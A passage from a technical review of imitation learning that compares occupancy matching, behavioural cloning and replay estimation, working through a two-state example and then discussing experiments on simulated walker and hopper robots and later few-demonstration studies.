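$$2q^2w^2+2(H-1)\Big(\delta-\frac{qw}{2}\Big)^2.$$

For $\delta>0$, setting the derivative to zero gives

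$$w=\frac{2\delta\,(H-1)}{q\,(H+3)},$$

or $w=1$ if this exceeds 1. With $H=10$, $q=0.1$ and 55 of 100 demonstrations in state 2, $\delta$ is 0.05 and $w=9/13\approx0.69$. The learner still takes the wrong action on most of its visits, and its gap is 0.31, compared with 0.45 under absolute differences. (If it can also change its later actions, $w$ is 0.63.)

The next table varies the horizon for the same $q$ and $\delta$.

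| Horizon $H$ | Probability of a2, absolute differences | Probability of a2, squared differences |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | 0 | 0.20 |
| 4 | 1 | 0.43 |
| 10 | 1 | 0.69 |
| 100 | 1 | 0.96 |

Squaring the penalty improves the result at $H=4$ but worsens it at $H=2$. The squared penalty for a small departure from the recorded action is close to zero, so any positive $\delta$ causes some departure.

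More data shows why a fast rate for a quadratic loss is compatible with this failure. Keep $H=10$ and $q=1/\sqrt N$, and let $\delta$ be one standard deviation each time:

| Demonstrations | Probability of a2 | Squared loss against the expert's true frequencies | Imitation gap |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 100 | 0.69 | 0.031 | 0.31 |
| 10,000 | 0.69 | 0.00031 | 0.031 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.69 | 0.0000031 | 0.0031 |

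The squared loss falls as $1/N$, while the imitation gap falls only as $1/\sqrt N$, because a frequency error of order $1/\sqrt N$ is squared in the loss but reduces the reward in direct proportion. The theorem and this example are therefore consistent, since they measure performance differently.

### The same task with the weighted penalty

Zhou and colleagues' penalty works better here than plain squared differences. It divides each squared difference by the pair's frequency, so it heavily penalises even a little use of an action absent from the data, as GAIL's divergence does. With $\alpha=1$, $\omega=\tfrac12$, $H=10$ and no KL term, the best-fitting policy copies the expert when fewer than 55 of the 100 demonstrations are in state 2. It takes a2 on about 8% of its visits when 55 are, and on about 45% when 60 are. At 10,000 demonstrations, a mistake would almost never happen, because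 the sample would have to favour state 2 by more than eight standard deviations.

This protection depends on the expert never taking a2. If the expert chose a1 and a2 with equal probability and state 2 were common, both actions would be in the data and small departures would again be penalised very little. The learner's excess use of a2 would be proportional to $\delta$, and in about half of all datasets the learner would lose reward of order $1/\sqrt N$.

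The choice of reference policy can matter more than the quadratic penalty. Zhou and colleagues suggest using a cloned policy as the reference. In the two-state task, a policy cloned from exact counts gives a2 zero probability wherever the data show the expert's action, so any use of a2 there would make the KL divergence from the reference infinite. The learner would then copy the expert regardless of the coin tosses. With a uniformly random reference, the learner would instead take a2 some of the time, even with unlimited demonstrations.

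## Simulated walking and hopping with few demonstrations

The best-fitting policy can be computed exactly in a two-state task, but not for a robot with continuous joint angles and speeds. Swamy and colleagues therefore used neural networks to test replay estimation on a simulated two-legged walker and one-legged hopper. Replay estimation earned higher returns than plain matching from the same demonstrations, as one would expect if sampling error was misleading the matching learner, though other explanations also fit the results.

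### What the theory predicts for these tasks

The paper also has a plot comparing cloning, matching and replay in finite problems, which shows their theoretical rates rather than simulation results.

The robot tasks last about 1,000 steps and have at most 18 demonstrations. Even with only two states, replay would need more than $|\mathcal S|H=2{,}000$ demonstrations for a better rate than matching, and cloning would need more than $|\mathcal S|H^2$, or two million. The worst-case rates for finite problems therefore predict no advantage for replay with so few demonstrations.

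The guarantee for parameterized policies is more favourable. If cloning's rate were a quarter of the maximum return, replay's rate would be half of matching's. The experiments can show whether a corrected target helps, but they can't confirm how the gap shrinks with $N$ or grows with $H$.

### Measuring uncertainty when states never repeat

In a continuous space, a learner almost never meets exactly the same state twice, so it can't look up whether the demonstrations contain it. Swamy and colleagues instead estimate how uncertain the cloned policy is about the expert's action. They convert this uncertainty $u(s)$ into a weight between 0 and 1:

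$$\mathcal M(s)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(\mu-u(s))/\beta}}.$$

The weight is one half when $u(s)=\mu$, and a smaller $\beta$ makes it change more sharply around that point. The paper compares four uncertainty measures. The last column shows how well the resulting prefix weights correlate with the ideal ones on the cloned policy's own episodes, as Swamy and colleagues report in the conference version.

| Measure | Uncertainty $u(s)$ | Correlation with ideal weights |
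| --- | --- | --- |
| EXP (ideal) | Distance between the clone's action and the expert's | 1 |
| MAX | Largest distance between the actions of any two of five clones | 0.94 |
| VAR | Variance of the five clones' actions | 0.92 |
| RND | Distance between the clone's action and that of a second network | 0.92 |

EXP requires asking the expert about new states, so it is only a benchmark. RND, adapted from random network distillation, trains a second network to copy the clone's output on the expert's states, and the two tend to disagree on other states. MAX and VAR use an ensemble of clones that learn from the same demonstrations but start from different random weights.

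MAX worked best and did notably well on the noisy walker, so Swamy and colleagues used it for the remaining experiments. Its lead in correlation is small, though, and the three practical measures correlate with one another at 0.96 to 0.98. VAR has a clearer weakness because it gives high weights too often, which is the more harmful kind of error. None of the three can detect a mistake that all the networks share.

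The product of weights in the theory shrinks too quickly over 1,000 steps. With the walker's settings for MAX ($\mu=0.35$ and $\beta=0.1$), it would fall to about $10^{-13}$ even if the five clones always agreed perfectly. Swamy and colleagues therefore average the uncertainty over the steps so far and compute the weight from that average.

Averaging uncertainty over steps can hide a serious disagreement at one of them. Suppose the uncertainty is 0.1 at 99 steps and 1.0 at the hundredth. The hundredth step has a weight of 0.0015 on its own, and multiplying the weights would carry that low value forward to every later step. The average uncertainty is only 0.109, which gives a weight of 0.92. The simulated robot may now be somewhere the expert would never have gone, but its later states still count almost fully towards the target.

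### How the experiments worked

The tasks come from PyBullet, a physics simulator. Swamy and colleagues trained the experts by reinforcement learning and gave the learners 6, 12 or 18 demonstrations. In most experiments, the cloned policy learned from all but two of the demonstrations. Replay then added 100 simulated episodes of this policy. The results are averages over five runs.

Unlike in the theory, the raw part of the target came from the whole dataset, not only from the held-out demonstrations in $D_2$, because this gave slightly better returns. The raw counts were therefore not independent of the clones.

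The matching baseline is an improved version of GAIL with a more efficient reinforcement learning algorithm, a different optimiser and a penalty on steep gradients in the discriminator. It also replaces the Jensen-Shannon divergence with a Wasserstein distance, which measures how far probability has to move to turn one distribution into another, so nearby states count as similar. Changing the distance alone lowered the return, but the complete baseline did much better than the original GAIL.

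Exact total variation matching would be useless in these tasks because a policy's states almost never coincide with the recorded ones, so nearly every policy would be at the maximum distance from the data. The lower bound from the two-state task therefore doesn't apply directly to this baseline, although a smooth discriminator can still detect chance differences between distant groups of states.

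### Returns on the walker and the hopper

The paper plots the returns but doesn't tabulate them. The next table summarises the paper's description of each plot and gives the highest value marked on the plot's vertical axis, which shows the scale but is not a measured return.

| Task | Demonstrations | Result | Highest axis label |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Walker, nearly deterministic | 12 | Replay nearly matches the expert, while matching makes little progress | 2,000 |
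| Walker with action noise | 12 | Replay matches the expert, while matching does not | 1,500 |
| Walker with action noise | 6, 12, 18 | Replay improves on matching | 1,250 |
| Hopper with action noise | 6, 12, 18 | Replay improves on matching | 2,000 |
| Walker with perturbed start | 6, 12, 18 | Replay and matching beat cloning | 600 |
| Hopper with perturbed start | 6, 12, 18 | Replay and matching beat cloning | 600 |

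In the noisy tasks, every action receives independent random noise, with a standard deviation of 0.5 for the walker and 0.1 for the hopper. The experts for these tasks also trained with noise. The plots across dataset sizes include cloning, but the accompanying text compares replay only with matching.

Swamy and colleagues report in a footnote that they kept tuning the baseline after first publishing the paper and also fixed bugs in their implementation of replay. In the updated plots for the noisy tasks, matching scores higher than before and replay scores lower, but replay is still significantly ahead. The footnote mentions no such update for the nearly deterministic walker, where the original difference was very large.

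In the perturbed tasks, the learner starts with a tiny random velocity (standard deviation $10^{-7}$), whereas the expert starts from rest in every demonstration. Cloning's return drops sharply, and the paper does not explain why so small a change matters so much. Matching and replay can practise from the perturbed starts, so their advantage shows the benefit of interaction when states are unfamiliar, but it provides little evidence about chance errors in the recorded frequencies.

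Replay also had less influence in these tasks. With $\mu=0.0001$ and $\beta=0.01$, a simulated state's weight never exceeds 0.5025, even when all the clones agree. The low axis labels suggest that no method came close to the returns on the standard walker.

### Sampling error or optimisation error

Action noise makes the recorded episodes differ by chance, and replay averages over 100 simulated episodes instead of at most 18 real ones. The gains on the noisy tasks therefore fit the sampling-error explanation well.

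The walker is nearly deterministic, so the randomness must come from elsewhere, and Swamy and colleagues suggest that the random starting state is enough. Increasing the number of starting states from 12 to 100 would reduce the sampling error in an average over starts by a factor of about 2.9, provided that the clone acts correctly for the rest of the episode. If random starts explain the gain, it should disappear when every episode starts in the same state, but they did not test this.

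The matching learner's poor result on this walker looks more like a training failure than an effect of sampling error. A competent expert walks in all 12 demonstrations, so a policy that closely reproduced their frequencies should walk too. In the two-state task, the matching learner went wrong by fitting the data better than the expert's own policy did. On this walker it hardly makes progress, so it probably fits the data worse than the expert's policy does.

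One could try to tell the two errors apart by recording many new expert episodes and measuring their distance from the training demonstrations. If the learner is closer to the demonstrations than the new episodes are, it may be fitting chance errors. If it is further away, the optimiser has not found the best fit. The paper reports only returns, so it does not show which happened.

Replay could also make training easier in ways unrelated to rare states. A discriminator can memorise 12 trajectories more easily than 112. The simulated episodes come from a neural network policy, so they may be easier for the learner to reproduce than the expert's. Giving the matching baseline 100 extra real demonstrations would show how much a better estimate helps by itself. Matching only the simulated episodes would show how much of the gain comes from imitating the clone.

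According to the footnote, further tuning raised matching's return, so implementation affects performance. The matching baseline also needed careful tuning of how often the discriminator updates.

Swamy and colleagues didn't count wrong actions at rare states. To compute the EXP weights, they already had to query the expert in states that the clone reached. Querying the expert in states that the matching learner reached would have shown where that learner departed from the expert, and whether those states were rare in the demonstrations.

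### Later comparisons with few demonstrations

Studies from 2025 and 2026 vary the number of demonstrations or measure the distance from the expert, but none appears to isolate the effect of sampling error. *Latent Wasserstein Adversarial Imitation Learning* (2026), which has the clearest numbers, reports the following scores for its adversarial method on four simulated robots, where a score near 100 is roughly expert level.

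| Expert data | Hopper | HalfCheetah | Walker2D | Ant | Average |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 trajectory | 108.84 | 90.40 | 106.51 | 90.53 | 99.07 |
| 5 trajectories | 107.42 | 91.96 | 107.05 | 88.37 | 98.70 |
| 10 trajectories | 108.11 | 92.15 | 106.64 | 89.42 | 99.08 |
| Full dataset (1 million transitions) | 109.21 | 94.07 | 104.59 | 90.72 | 99.65 |

Using ten independent trajectories instead of one should cut sampling error by a factor of about 3.2, but the average score changes by only 0.01. The scores are already close to expert level, which leaves little room for improvement, and differences of a few points are within the reported variation. Walking is also repetitive, so a long trajectory passes through similar states many times, and a method that pools all the steps can estimate well how often common states occur from a single demonstration. In the two-state task, by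 contrast, one coin toss decides the rest of the episode.

*IL-SOAR* (2025) likewise found similar average performance over three runs with 1 and 16 expert trajectories, except for the humanoid and ant robots when the demonstrations contained only states. *RIZE* (2025) used 3 and 10 trajectories and five runs, but compared its method only with other online imitation methods. It also plotted the top 25% of episode returns, which would hide a failure that affects only some episodes. *Model Predictive Adversarial Imitation Learning for Planning from Observation* (2025) varied the number of demonstrations for three adversarial methods, but included cloning only in a separate test on unfamiliar states.

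Chirra, Teoh and colleagues (2025), in *On Discovering Algorithms for Adversarial Imitation Learning*, measured the Wasserstein distance between the learner's episodes and the demonstrations, as well as return. They used 10 demonstrations per task and kept every 20th step, which leaves about 500 state-action pairs for a 1,000-step robot task. A language model proposed formulas for turning the discriminator's output into a reward, and a search kept the formulas that gave the smallest distance. The winning formula gave higher returns than GAIL's on tasks outside the search, averaged over 16 runs.

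With the same amount of data, the change in return shows how much the training signal matters. This change can reflect differences between the formulas' best-fitting policies as well as optimisation error. A small distance from the demonstrations doesn't show whether the learner is close to the expert's true frequencies or has fitted chance errors in the sample.

In an earlier study, *Offline Imitation from Observation via Primal Wasserstein State Occupancy Matching*, Yan, Schwing and Wang (2024) removed most of the optimisation error by using numerical solvers to find the best-fitting policies. They generated random tasks with 20 states and 4 actions. The expert data contained between 10 and 10,000 samples of states without actions, and they estimated the transitions from a separate dataset of random behaviour. They set the distance between every pair of different states to 1, which makes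 the Wasserstein distance equal to TV distance. One version of their method was therefore almost exactly TV matching on states alone.

This version and a regularised one had the lowest regret (the study's term for the imitation gap) at every dataset size. The experiment compares matching methods only with one another, because cloning would need the expert's actions. It also does not separate sampling error in the expert's frequencies from errors in the estimated transitions.

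Yan and colleagues measured TV distance and regret separately. LobsDICE, a competing method that matches pairs of consecutive states, had the lowest TV distance to an expert that acted almost at random, but it had high regret when the expert was deterministic. Because the two results involve different experts, they do not show that a closer fit caused the high regret.
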